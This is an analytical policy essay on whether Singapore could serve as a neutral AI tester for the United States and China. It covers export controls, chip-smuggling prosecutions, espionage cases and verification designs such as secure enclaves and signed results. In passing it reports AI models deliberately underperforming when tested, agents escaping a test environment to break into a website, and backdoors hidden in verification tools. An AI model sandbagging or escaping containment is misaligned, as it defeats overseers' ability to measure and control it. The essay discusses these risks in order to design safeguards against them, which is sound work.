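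The Chinese officials involved also differed. The head of the foreign ministry's arms control department co-chaired the British meeting, whereas Singapore's main partners in these AI talks have been China's data administration and internet regulator. Those agencies are suited to discussing chatbot standards, but China's security officials would have to be involved if Beijing were to rely on Singapore's findings about American systems, and there is much less sign of their involvement. Singapore has at least approached the experts who advise on such questions. In August 2026 diplomats from its embassy discussed AI governance, US-China relations and security at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, according to the centre (CISS 2026).

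Singapore was also making AI agreements with America's friends. On 24 November, a day after the council with China, Wong signed a joint statement on AI in Canberra with the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese. Albanese said it committed both countries to help shape regional and global approaches to AI and to keep the technology under human control. Xinhua's *Australia, Singapore to deepen cooperation on AI, essential supplies* (2026) reported the statement and Albanese's remarks without complaint, which fits the view that Beijing expects Singapore to work with everybody.

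### Chinese cars, models and scientists

On 21 November, at the end of his visit, Wong told reporters that Singapore wants to remain a place where companies can test and deploy American, Chinese and other foreign technologies. Three days earlier, in an article for a Singapore newspaper, he had called openness an important foundation of the relationship with China (The Straits Times' *Singapore and China* (2026)). Ministers have held this position for some time. When he was education minister, Chan Chun Sing said what mattered about an AI tool was whether it would benefit Singapore, "wherever it comes from" (Asia News Network's *Singapore aims to be a trusted, neutral hub for collaboration*). At the same event, the president of one Singapore university said the university works with both Meta and Alibaba.

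Wong's example was self-driving cars. Yew reports that the Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide are running commercial trials in Singapore, while the American company Waymo plans to start a ride-hailing service there in 2028. The example may be stronger than Wong intended, because Singapore tests these vehicles. Before a self-driving vehicle can use public roads, it has to pass a safety assessment that begins on a closed circuit with traffic lights, a bus stop and a rain machine. Nanyang Technological University, which also houses the AI Safety Institute, helps run the test centre. WeRide's driverless bus received its permits for road tests in late 2023.

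Singapore's tests of WeRide's buses are AI testing in the ordinary sense, and they count as participation. A Chinese developer brings its system to Singapore, Singapore's testers check how it behaves, and the company can't go ahead if the system fails. Beijing has allowed this with a technology it cares about a good deal. The reasons are mostly commercial, though. WeRide also seeks permits in Abu Dhabi and Switzerland and follows the local rules there. And the company reveals few secrets in a driving test, because testers can check that the bus stops for pedestrians without obtaining its software.

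Beijing has tolerated Singapore's work with Chinese language models. AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. It built earlier versions on models from Meta and Google, but in November 2025 it released one based on Alibaba's Qwen, in partnership with Alibaba's cloud business. AI Singapore also publishes a ranking of how well different models, including Qwen, handle the region's languages. However, anyone can download the Qwen model it built on, so neither Alibaba nor Beijing had to disclose anything, and a low score in Tamil or Thai is unlikely to offend security officials.

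SenseTime, a Chinese company best known for facial recognition, has also joined the AI Verify Foundation, which develops Singapore's testing tools. Press reports listed it among the first general members when the foundation launched in June 2023. The United States had already put SenseTime on a trade blacklist, so Singapore was not simply following Washington in deciding which companies to admit. Membership is a modest form of participation, because a member can help shape the tools and attend meetings without submitting a model.

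Chinese scientists have gone further than Chinese companies in discussing what testers should look for. In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 researchers from 11 countries to agree on priorities for research into AI safety. The resulting Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in May, divides that research into three parts: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and controlling systems once they are in use. The first part covers the science of testing, including how to measure dangerous abilities. Two Tsinghua professors, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, sat on the planning committee with American, Canadian and Singaporean colleagues, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended.

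Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who was also on the committee, told *Wired* that Singapore is among the few countries that get on well with both East and West. He said Singapore expects other countries to build the most powerful AI, so it has an interest in getting those countries to talk to each other. Xue, who has chaired a committee of experts advising the Chinese government on AI governance, called the document a promising sign that the world was coming together on safety. He was praising the research agenda and did not propose Singapore as a tester. The participants came as individuals, and the Consensus does not bind their employers or governments.

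So the Consensus does not show Chinese acceptance to any of the four degrees, but it does have practical value. If Singapore later asked a Chinese laboratory to take part in a test, somebody there would probably already know the method and have helped to debate it. That would partly answer the complaint that Americans and Singaporeans have been designing the tests on their own since 2023.

### Why a Chinese developer might want Singapore's approval

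Wong also said that Singapore offers companies a platform to show their technology and perhaps expand into Southeast Asia. A good test report could help a Chinese AI company do both. Suppose that a bank in Jakarta is choosing between a Qwen model and an American one, and its directors have heard American warnings about Chinese AI. A favourable report from a laboratory in Shanghai would not reassure them much, but one from Singapore might, because they would not expect a security partner of the United States to favour Alibaba, Qwen's developer. Singapore's American ties worry Chinese security officials, but they would also make the report more useful to Chinese companies selling abroad.

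Chinese policy is pushing companies towards the same market. At the November summit of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, in Manila, China proposed making 2027 the Year of ASEAN-China AI Cooperation, and Wong called for closer cooperation with China on AI (Shah 2026, *AI can unlock opportunities for ASEAN and China*). Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027. Tan Khee Giap, who chairs Singapore's committee for Pacific economic cooperation, had already made a commercial case in May, arguing that the two countries could help turn AI into a regional public good, with China supplying much of the technology (Pan 2026, *China, Singapore Should Boost AI Cooperation to Benefit ASEAN, SINCPEC Chair Says*).

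This incentive works only when a company expects a good result, since otherwise it can stay away. A company can also choose which model to submit and may insist on a say over publication. Beijing could also tell its companies to stop participating, as it stopped the sale of Manus to Meta. If Alibaba or DeepSeek signed an agreement like those Singapore has with Microsoft and Anthropic, and then let Singapore publish a result the company disliked, that would be far better evidence of participation than anything in the November speeches.

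### Where China already takes Singapore's word

China and Singapore accept each other's checks in other fields, though such recognition is harder to find in AI. In 2012 their customs services agreed to recognise each other's certified traders. When Singapore's customs officers examine a company's security and certify the company, Chinese officers treat its shipments as lower risk and inspect them less often.

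In a newer example, the Singapore Academy of Law and a certification authority in Shanghai were running a pilot in 2025 in which each side would recognise digital certificates issued by the other country's appointed bodies, according to MDDI. These certificates confirm that a public document is genuine, which helps companies that need to register in both countries. The stakes are low, but each side must trust the other about a fact it has not checked itself.

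AI testing could follow the customs model in some areas. The CAC might accept Singapore's results on, for example, how often a chatbot gives wrong medical advice in English, and keep its own tests for everything else. It would be much less likely to give up its checks on political content, since Singapore is neither willing nor able to apply Chinese censorship rules. Even a narrow agreement would save Chinese developers some repeated work and give the CAC an easy way to find out how good Singapore's testers are.

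Little of this history is evidence that China would rely on Singapore's AI tests, because Chinese inspectors can always open the next container, but Beijing could not recheck an American model in the same way. Wong also conceded in Beijing that some split between American and Chinese technology may be inevitable in sensitive, high-end areas, though he hoped countries would remain free to use both in other sectors. The most capable AI models are among the most sensitive and advanced technologies, so Singapore's prime minister appears to doubt that it can stay equally open to both sides where a trusted tester would matter most. Yew reports that he also warned Chinese companies during the visit not to abuse Singapore's trusted position to get around American export controls.

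## The case that the United States would be harder to satisfy

Singapore's dealings with China may make it a more acceptable tester to Beijing, but a tester has to hold secrets, and an American security official could see each of those dealings as a way for secrets to leak. On this view, Singapore's openness to China is a bigger obstacle than its defence ties with the United States, because Washington would expect some leaks.

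Washington may also have more to lose than Beijing. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, calls the United States the global leader in advanced computing and AI in its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (The administration now officially writes "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence".) If the bureau is right, a leak from a shared laboratory would usually help China more than the United States. Washington also needs the laboratory less, because its evaluators at CAISI can work with American developers and test China's open-weight models. Singapore could offer them a look at unreleased Chinese models, but presumably only if American companies submitted theirs too.

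American companies already cooperate with Singapore on testing, as the Microsoft and Anthropic agreements show, and there is no public sign that the US government objects. It might object if the same laboratory also worked for the Chinese government.

### The export rule of November 2026

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train and run large AI models. Chinese companies could still rent time on such chips in other countries. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

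A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, closes much of this gap. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule treats companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo the same way, along with the foreign subsidiaries of all these companies. The bureau will judge applications case by case. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks products for an online shopper.

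Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. That is a small number for a commercial data centre but more than most tests of a finished model would need.

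The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The bureau says it chose these five countries because they "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold to a permitted buyer may end up with a forbidden one. Elsewhere in the rule it calls the risk "unacceptable". In using these phrases, the bureau does not accuse the five governments of helping. But it also warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system.

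If Nanyang Technological University wanted to buy advanced Nvidia servers for testing at the AI Safety Institute, the seller would need a licence from Washington. The institute could avoid this by renting servers from Amazon or Microsoft in Singapore, but a Chinese developer would be reluctant to put an unreleased model on an American company's machines.

It is hard to know how carefully Washington weighed Singapore's place on the list. *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put off adding the country several times and added it only after his department came under fire. The listing may therefore be partly a response to a political scandal in Washington, so we should be more cautious about reading it as a considered judgment of Singapore. Still, if Singapore's standing in Washington can fall this quickly,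 that is not very reassuring for a would-be tester.

### Megaspeed

The scandal concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud computing company that began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate that the company's affiliates imported at least US$4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) mentions allegations that Megaspeed funnelled more than US$7.5 billion of chip shipments to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Until the November rule, a data centre in Malaysia could legally rent computing power to Alibaba, so the case against Megaspeed depends a good deal on whether chips physically went to China or whether somebody lied about their destination.

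American investigators began looking at Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement from the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. That month, American agents and Singaporean officers inspected its premises together and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the statement calls the company's chief executive. The Justice Department has since taken over the criminal investigation.

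The case became front-page news on 8 November 2026, with reports of a relationship between Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. American officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, a claim China called "groundless", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

Singapore's police and customs service opened their own investigation in February 2025. They found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had made false declarations about server purchases, and cited the limited information they had received (Koh, 2026, *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*). The home affairs ministry said Singapore had not investigated her for espionage. It also complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help despite repeated requests,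 especially over Super Micro, an American server supplier.

On 23 November the bureau put Megaspeed and six related firms on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. One of the six is a Singapore company owned by Alibaba. American suppliers now need a licence to sell these firms anything covered by US export controls, and the bureau will normally refuse it. The bureau cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. The United States and Singapore were still investigating Megaspeed when the bureau acted.

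### The server prosecutions

Singapore has gone further in a separate case, which began with an anonymous tip about servers being sent to Malaysia. Police say three executives of the Aperia Group, a set of Singapore technology companies, told the suppliers Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of servers it was buying. Prosecutors say the allegedly false statements were made between November 2023 and February 2025 (Chua 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). The servers may have contained Nvidia chips, and it is not publicly known where they went after Malaysia.

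Aperia's former chief executive, Alan Wei, faces 11 charges of fraud and money laundering. Prosecutors accuse Wei of spending more than S$38 million of the proceeds on a house, and lawyers for Wei and the companies say they will contest every charge (Alkhatib (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*). Police have barred anyone from selling the house, which they value at about S$55 million, and have seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

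The newest defendant, Shi Bingzhe, appeared in court on 13 November 2026 on 41 charges. Two companies linked to Shi bought 917 servers from Aperia, allegedly with good reason to think the servers came from fraud. If each server held eight chips, as AI servers often do, the servers would have held more than 7,300 chips in total. Singapore has charged five people and six companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), and the cases are pending.

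The defendants are charged with deceiving their suppliers or handling the proceeds, not with breaking American export rules. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the government says that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expects companies to take them into account. A trader who sent the same servers on to China without deceiving anyone might therefore break American law but no Singaporean law. This position lets Singapore tell Beijing that it isn't policing China on Washington's behalf, but American officials are unlikely to like the gap it leaves in enforcement.

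### Singapore's reply and Helberg's praise

Hours after the United States announced the chip rule, two Singapore ministries said they were studying it and talking to American officials about "trusted access" for Singapore companies. They added that they do not condone companies "using their association with Singapore" to get around other countries' laws, including export controls (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). When Josephine Teo, the digital minister, was asked whether Megaspeed had damaged relations, she said that there was still a strong basis for cooperation with Washington and that people should look at the whole relationship (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*).

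Two weeks later, on 1 December, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told reporters that Washington wanted Singapore to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres". He said that Singapore had a strong record of working with American export officials and that "trustworthy entities" would keep their access to American technology, according to Garekar (2026), in *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*.

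Both signals can be sincere, even though Helberg's department exists to look after relations with foreign governments and he was speaking to a region worried about its chip supply. The rule is about where chips may end up, while Helberg was talking mostly about how a government behaves. Foreigners can easily set up companies in Singapore, and companies there buy many goods that are shipped elsewhere. A minister told Parliament in February 2025 that goods physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, and that the rest of what Nvidia billed to companies there never entered the country. These conditions will attract people who want to hide where a chip is going, even if Singapore's police are honest and cooperate well.

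A licence system can also accommodate both views. Washington can require every non-American buyer in Singapore to apply, then approve those it trusts, which would probably include a laboratory at a public university. If the bureau quickly approved chips for Singapore's testers in the coming months, that would be better evidence of trust than any of Helberg's statements.

Prime Minister Wong has also said that Singapore's government can facilitate American checks on how companies there use advanced chips. This should please Washington, but Beijing would probably ask whether the checks might one day extend to a laboratory that held a Chinese model.

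### Spies and hackers

Chips are only a rough guide to how well Singapore keeps secrets. Some espionage and hacking cases are closer to the point.

Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean doctoral student, pleaded guilty in Washington in July 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of a foreign power. He admitted that Chinese intelligence officers had recruited him after he visited Beijing in 2015. At their direction, he set up a fake consultancy and advertised jobs online. More than 400 people sent him their CVs, most of them American military or government staff with security clearances. He paid some of his contacts for reports, including one who worked with the US Air Force on the F-35B programme and an army officer at the Pentagon. A judge sentenced Yeo to 14 months in prison, and Singapore detained him when he returned.

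In this case, Chinese intelligence recruited a Singaporean to approach Americans, who may find a Singaporean less alarming than a Chinese contact. Americans gave away the information, and the case does not show a leak from the Singapore government. Yeo held no official post, and Singapore's Internal Security Department said that he had applied unsuccessfully for government jobs with access to secrets.

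Earlier, in 2017, Singapore had expelled Huang Jing, a professor in the same university department who had supervised Yeo's doctorate. It accused him of working with a foreign country's intelligence agents to influence Singapore's policy. Huang denied it, and Singapore never named the country. Both cases suggest that universities are attractive places to recruit, which matters because Singapore's AI Safety Institute is also at a university, though a different one.

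The intrusion by UNC3886 was larger. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, gave that name to a group of hackers it links to China. In July 2025 K. Shanmugam, Singapore's minister for national security, announced that the group was attacking the country's critical infrastructure. He did not name China, and the Chinese embassy rejected press reports that did. In February 2026 the government disclosed that the hackers had targeted all four main telecoms operators and got into parts of their networks. They took a small amount of technical data, but investigators found no evidence that they had stolen customer records or disrupted services.

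A capable group, probably Chinese, got into well-defended networks in Singapore, and Singapore detected the intrusion and disclosed it publicly. In 2024 American officials revealed that a separate Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, had also broken into several American telecoms companies and taken large numbers of call records. American officials would have a strong reason to worry about hackers breaking into a laboratory in Singapore, but they would have much the same reason to worry about one in Maryland.

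In an embarrassing breach of Singapore's public health system in 2018, hackers took the personal details of 1.5 million patients and repeatedly searched for the prime minister's. An official inquiry found that staff had noticed signs of the attack but responded too slowly. A state laboratory would presumably have better-trained people, but it would also hold material that foreign agencies would want far more than medical records.

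### What a tester would hold

The harm from a leak would depend on what the tester had. The most valuable item would be the model's weights, or trained parameters. Anyone who copied them and had enough chips could run the model, remove its safeguards and build on it without paying for the original research, and the developer could never get the weights back. The November rule formally makes weights easier to send abroad, because it deletes an export category that the previous administration created for them but nobody enforced. Washington has other ways to intervene, as its June cutoff of Anthropic's models showed.

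A tester might also learn what an unreleased model can do. If Singapore's staff found that an American model could break into well-defended company networks unaided, Beijing could learn from that fact alone how far ahead the United States was and what Chinese laboratories should aim for. The finding would fit in one sentence, so no computer security could stop a staff member from repeating it. Washington could not keep all such knowledge from Beijing and still have a useful arrangement, since Beijing would want a tester partly to learn whether American models had dangerous abilities.

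A test can also uncover weaknesses. Some are in the model itself, such as a phrasing that gets past its safeguards, and the developer can often fix these before many people find out. Others are in ordinary software. A tester who measures a model's hacking skill may end up with a list of previously unknown flaws in email servers or firewalls that American agencies use, which an attacker could exploit the same day. American intelligence agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use, and might not want a foreign laboratory to discover them.

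Of a model's secrets, Washington would probably least want to lose the weights, because whoever obtained them would have the model itself. But weights are also the easiest secret to withhold. A tester can do much of its work through a connection to a model that stays on the developer's machines, and there are ways to protect the weights when it needs more access. A model's weaknesses are much harder to keep from a tester, whose job is to find them. American objections might therefore centre on tests of hacking ability, which are also among the tests that a serious agreement between the United States and China would need most. A test for cultural stereotypes would raise hardly any of these problems.

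### From chip dealers to a state laboratory

The Megaspeed and Aperia cases seem to be weak evidence about such a laboratory. The accused are private traders who bought goods on the open market and, if the charges are true, lied for money. A laboratory would employ a small staff whom the government could vet, and nobody there would have the job of reselling anything. The United States has chip smuggling cases too, with 17 people charged by its Justice Department in six investigations under the present administration, and few would conclude from them that CAISI can't keep secrets.

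The cases offer little support for the idea that Singapore's authorities would quickly spot a leak that someone had taken trouble to hide. The alleged fraud at Aperia had gone on for more than a year before police brought charges, and the police started from a tip. American investigators were looking into Megaspeed before Singapore's were. This doesn't reflect very badly on Singapore, because it was not trying to enforce American export controls and had no particular reason to track servers passing through.

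The comparison with the chip trade would be more worrying if private firms did the testing. A small firm accredited under Singapore's new scheme could have undisclosed Chinese investors or clients, the kind of concealment American officials suspect in that trade. Washington could reasonably accept the Singaporean government's laboratory for sensitive work but refuse every accredited firm.

The two governments' dispute over evidence may be the more useful warning, because one accused the other of withholding help even though both wanted to know where the servers had gone. A testing arrangement would require them to share far more sensitive material about American companies that had broken no law.

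American arms sales are more direct evidence of whether Washington trusts the Singapore state with secrets. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey, a NATO ally, from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air defence system that might have gathered data on the aircraft. In January 2020, two months after American agents arrested Yeo, it approved the sale of F-35s to Singapore. American officials evidently thought that Singapore's armed forces could protect one of their most closely guarded technologies while the country traded heavily with China. But a laboratory that served both powers would have to receive Chinese developers, which an F-35 squadron does not, and answer their questions about its methods. It might also have to let them watch some of its tests.

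## The case that the testing arrangement matters more than the country

Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August that it was working with Singapore's AI Safety Institute and others on the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Singapore's testers could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see Singapore's questions or the model's answers. OpenMined, an American non-profit, wrote the software used for the evaluation.

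People who think the arrangement matters more than the country can base their case on tests like this one. They can accept that Singapore leans towards the United States and that hackers have broken into its networks. They can still argue that a laboratory cannot leak weights it never had, and that it would be foolish to misreport a result that Washington and Beijing could both check.

The test used a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains why two parties might trust one. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running, and anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. If the source code is public, anyone can also rebuild the software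 and compare fingerprints, so one honest person is enough to expose a switch to different software. Each side checks the fingerprint before sending its model or its questions, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved the code.

The trial was modest, and Google would not have lost much if the enclave had failed. Singapore tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that Google had been selling since 2025, with questions meant to draw out harmful content in a local context. Google also kept some of its own code in the system because replacing it would have taken too much engineering, so outsiders could not inspect everything. The testers had to trust this code and the Google services that signed and checked the fingerprint.

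### One test, step by step

Suppose the United States and China have agreed not to release any model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. An American company says its new model can't do this, and a laboratory in Singapore has to check that claim. Beijing suspects the laboratory will test the model too leniently.

The laboratory first needs a protocol, which sets out the practice networks the model must attack, the tools and time it gets, and what counts as success. A biased tester could rig the result at this stage, for instance by giving the model an hour for each attack when a real attacker would leave it running for a week. Beijing's main protection would be a veto, because both governments would have to approve the protocol and the test code. The laboratory would also have to use the same protocol on Chinese models, so lenient terms would help both sides.

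If the laboratory publishes the code as open source, each government's engineers can search it for anything hidden. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025) warn that a rival who helps build verification tools could hide a backdoor in them and use it to fake compliance. They suggest developing the tools in the open, with large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw.

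Singapore already has some of what this step requires. Its Project Moonshot toolkit for testing language models is open source. Singapore has also proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, that would make the results of benchmarks and red teaming easier to reproduce and compare, according to Enterprise Singapore, a government trade agency. China belongs to ISO, the standards body, so it can argue over the text. It had no such say in the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the renamed network of AI safety institutes that Singapore helped to found without China.

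Next, the laboratory identifies the model by its cryptographic hash, so that it can't quietly test an older and weaker one. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, 64 of them in one common version. Changing even one of the model's billions of weights produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. The company would give both governments the hash in advance. The enclave would then compute and sign the hash of whatever it had loaded, and observers from both powers would compare the two hashes without learning anything useful about the weights.

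The laboratory then runs the test on hardware with no internet connection, partly to protect others in case the AI escapes. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) recalls that OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment earlier in the year and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A biased tester might run different software from what the governments had approved, but the signed fingerprint would reveal this. It might also give the company the questions beforehand, which the fingerprint would not reveal. Each government could therefore add some questions of its own, encrypted so that only the enclave could open them.

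Observers can watch for cruder tricks, such as a staff member carrying out a storage drive. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect it to be difficult to give inspectors enough access to be sure they are watching the right model without letting them learn too much.

After the model has finished, a tester who wants it to look harmless can delete the attempts that succeeded. The enclave can prevent this by signing each record as it is created, and a second laboratory can repeat part of the test to check for altered records. If someone had altered 50 of 1,000 records and the second laboratory re-ran 100 chosen at random, it would have less than a 0.5% chance of missing every altered one. But language models often give a different answer each time, so the laboratory would have to reproduce the original random settings or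 compare overall success rates. Comparing success rates would catch only larger changes.

Grading is harder to protect. In a companion trial to Singapore's, with the same Gemini model, staff at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) read and graded the answers. The enclave could help to show which model had produced the answers, but not that AVERI had graded them fairly. Google could not challenge the grades because the answers were hidden from it to protect the questions, so careless or biased grading could go unnoticed. A second team could grade the same answers, perhaps a panel with members chosen by each side, an arrangement used in Korea after the 1953 armistice.

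Finally, the laboratory has to release the result. It could tell Washington first, delay bad news until the company had launched the model, or play it down in a summary. If the enclave sends a signed result to both governments at once, in a form agreed beforehand, the laboratory cannot edit it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a signed entry in a public log, tying the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The enclave's host could still switch it off if the test was going badly, but both governments would notice. The host has no other special power in the design that Trask and colleagues describe.

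### Singapore's accredited testers

Beijing might prefer a tester that does not work for the Singapore government. On 14 October 2026 Singapore named the first five private firms accredited under the scheme it had announced in May: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Chee reports that assessors looked at each firm's competence, track record, capacity and finances.

The accreditation is narrow. It lasts a year, and the head of IMDA, Ng Cher Pong, said it recognises specific skills and does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). The terms in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* refer to testing generative AI applications, and assessors compare a firm's services with guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for applications built on language models. An accredited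 firm's assessment does not cover changes the developer later makes to the system.

Accreditation should help a hospital that wants a competent tester for its chatbot. It is much less useful to a government worried about partiality, because none of the listed criteria covers who owns a firm, which governments it works for or whether its staff could hold state secrets. Resaro was a premier member of the AI Verify Foundation in 2025, a year before the foundation accredited it. That is normal enough in a small industry, but a suspicious official in Beijing would probably bring it up.

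Private firms might be more useful as the second laboratory than as the first. If three firms with different owners and clients repeated a test and got similar results, Beijing could dismiss the results only by believing that all three were biased in the same direction. The terms include a commitment to do business in Singapore but do not mention Singaporean ownership, so a Chinese-owned firm could presumably apply. Such a firm would reassure Beijing, but Washington would want to keep it well away from an American model. The firm could still mark anonymous answers or check the published code.

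### What the safeguards would miss

Anyone can check published test questions for bias, but developers can also train their models on them, deliberately or by accident. Trask and colleagues cite research by Xu and others in 2024 that found strong signs of this in roughly half of 31 models. Secret questions avoid the problem, but then everyone has to trust whoever wrote them. A partial compromise is to publish a hash of the secret questions before the test and the questions themselves a year later, when anyone could confirm they were unchanged and judge whether they were fair. This would work for questions about medical advice or cultural stereotypes, but not for questions about making a nerve agent, which nobody should publish.

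A model may also underperform on purpose when it detects a test, or its developer may have trained it to do so. Scher and Thiergart think that for sufficiently advanced systems it may be impossible to prove that a test has brought out everything the model can do. The more promising methods need deeper access. A tester might briefly train the model on the task to see whether a hidden skill appears, or examine its internal workings while it answers. This is awkward to do in an enclave, because both sides have to approve the code in advance, while a good investigator chooses each step after seeing the last result. For this kind of work, Scher and Thiergart suggest human inspectors in a data centre that both sides trust, though the governments would then have to rely again on people they had hoped not to have to trust.

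A hash shows which model the laboratory tested, but the company could release a different one, and developers often change their models between outside testing and release. Schnabl and colleagues propose that the company run the released model in an enclave too, and each user would get a signed statement linking the answers to the tested model. Their prototype ran on ordinary processors and was about 100 times slower than a graphics chip. Speed is less of an obstacle on newer hardware, since Trask and colleagues put the overhead for enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chip at under 5%.

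A government that wanted to hide a stronger model would not declare it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says a verifier has to check both that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that there are no large undeclared uses. To find undeclared uses, it discusses power meters and network monitors in data centres, tracking chips from the factory onwards, staff interviews, protection for whistleblowers and ordinary spying. Singapore could do very little of this from a laboratory at home, because its inspectors would need to get into data centres in Tennessee and Inner Mongolia.

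Delay is also a problem. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an agreement between the two powers holds only while each has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. In the double-blind trials, legal agreements and code review were a bigger bottleneck than the computing. If Singapore needed four months to arrange each test, a company might have a much stronger model by the time the result came out.

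Even an accurate test could help a rival. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the techniques testers use to get the best performance from a model can also improve a rival's models. A numerical score for a dangerous ability would also give a developer a target. They don't rule out joint evaluations between rivals, but for these reasons they consider them harder than joint research on verification methods or shared protocols. The laboratory could release only a pass or a fail, but then Beijing would not know how close the American model had come to the limit or whether to ask for a second opinion.

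### American chips in the enclave

The hardware may be the biggest difficulty for Beijing. An enclave protects its users only if the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer do not conspire against them. In the Gemini trials, Google ran the cloud, and Intel and Nvidia made the chips that protected the memory. Most customers can safely assume that such companies will not conspire, but a Chinese security official would remember that all three are subject to American law and that Washington suddenly cut off Anthropic's models in June.

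Chinese chips could do the same job in principle, and Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the companies that have built or announced enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on several kinds of hardware, so that each party can believe the result from the kind it trusts. But the secrets would be only as safe as the least secure chip. An American company is unlikely to load an unreleased model onto a Huawei machine just to make the result more convincing to Beijing.

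The chips may also not be secure enough. Intel reported that people found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technology of this kind. Scher and Thiergart add that Nvidia did not design its version to withstand advanced physical attacks, which a state would be likely to attempt if it had hours alone with the machine. The Gemini trials used only one graphics chip, while the largest models need many working together, which Trask and colleagues describe as the next step. Today's enclaves are probably adequate for a commercial chatbot, but it would be rash to trust one with the most valuable model in the world.

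Baker and colleagues also describe a cluster of computers that relies less on the security of any one chip. To test an American model, people whom China trusted would supply the computers and run them in an inner room, so China would know that the computers had not been rigged. People whom the United States trusted would control the outer room, search everyone who left, and block cables and radio signals so that only the agreed result got out. The United States would then know that the model's weights had stayed in the building, though it would probably insist on destroying the computers' memory afterwards.

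### What would be left for Singapore

Neither power would want such a cluster in the other's territory. Singapore could offer a building with reliable electricity and good connections to both countries. Its officials could stay outside both rooms if the two powers preferred. Americans and Chinese can both enter Singapore without a visa for short visits, which would help a laboratory that needed observers from each side at a few days' notice.

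Singapore would also have to provide legal protection. It could promise in a treaty, and then in a statute, that its police would not search the testing rooms or seize the machines, and it could make leaking a test result a serious crime. Washington would have to promise not to revoke the export licence for any American chips during a test. Without these guarantees, a company's lawyers would probably refuse to send a model, however good the encryption was.

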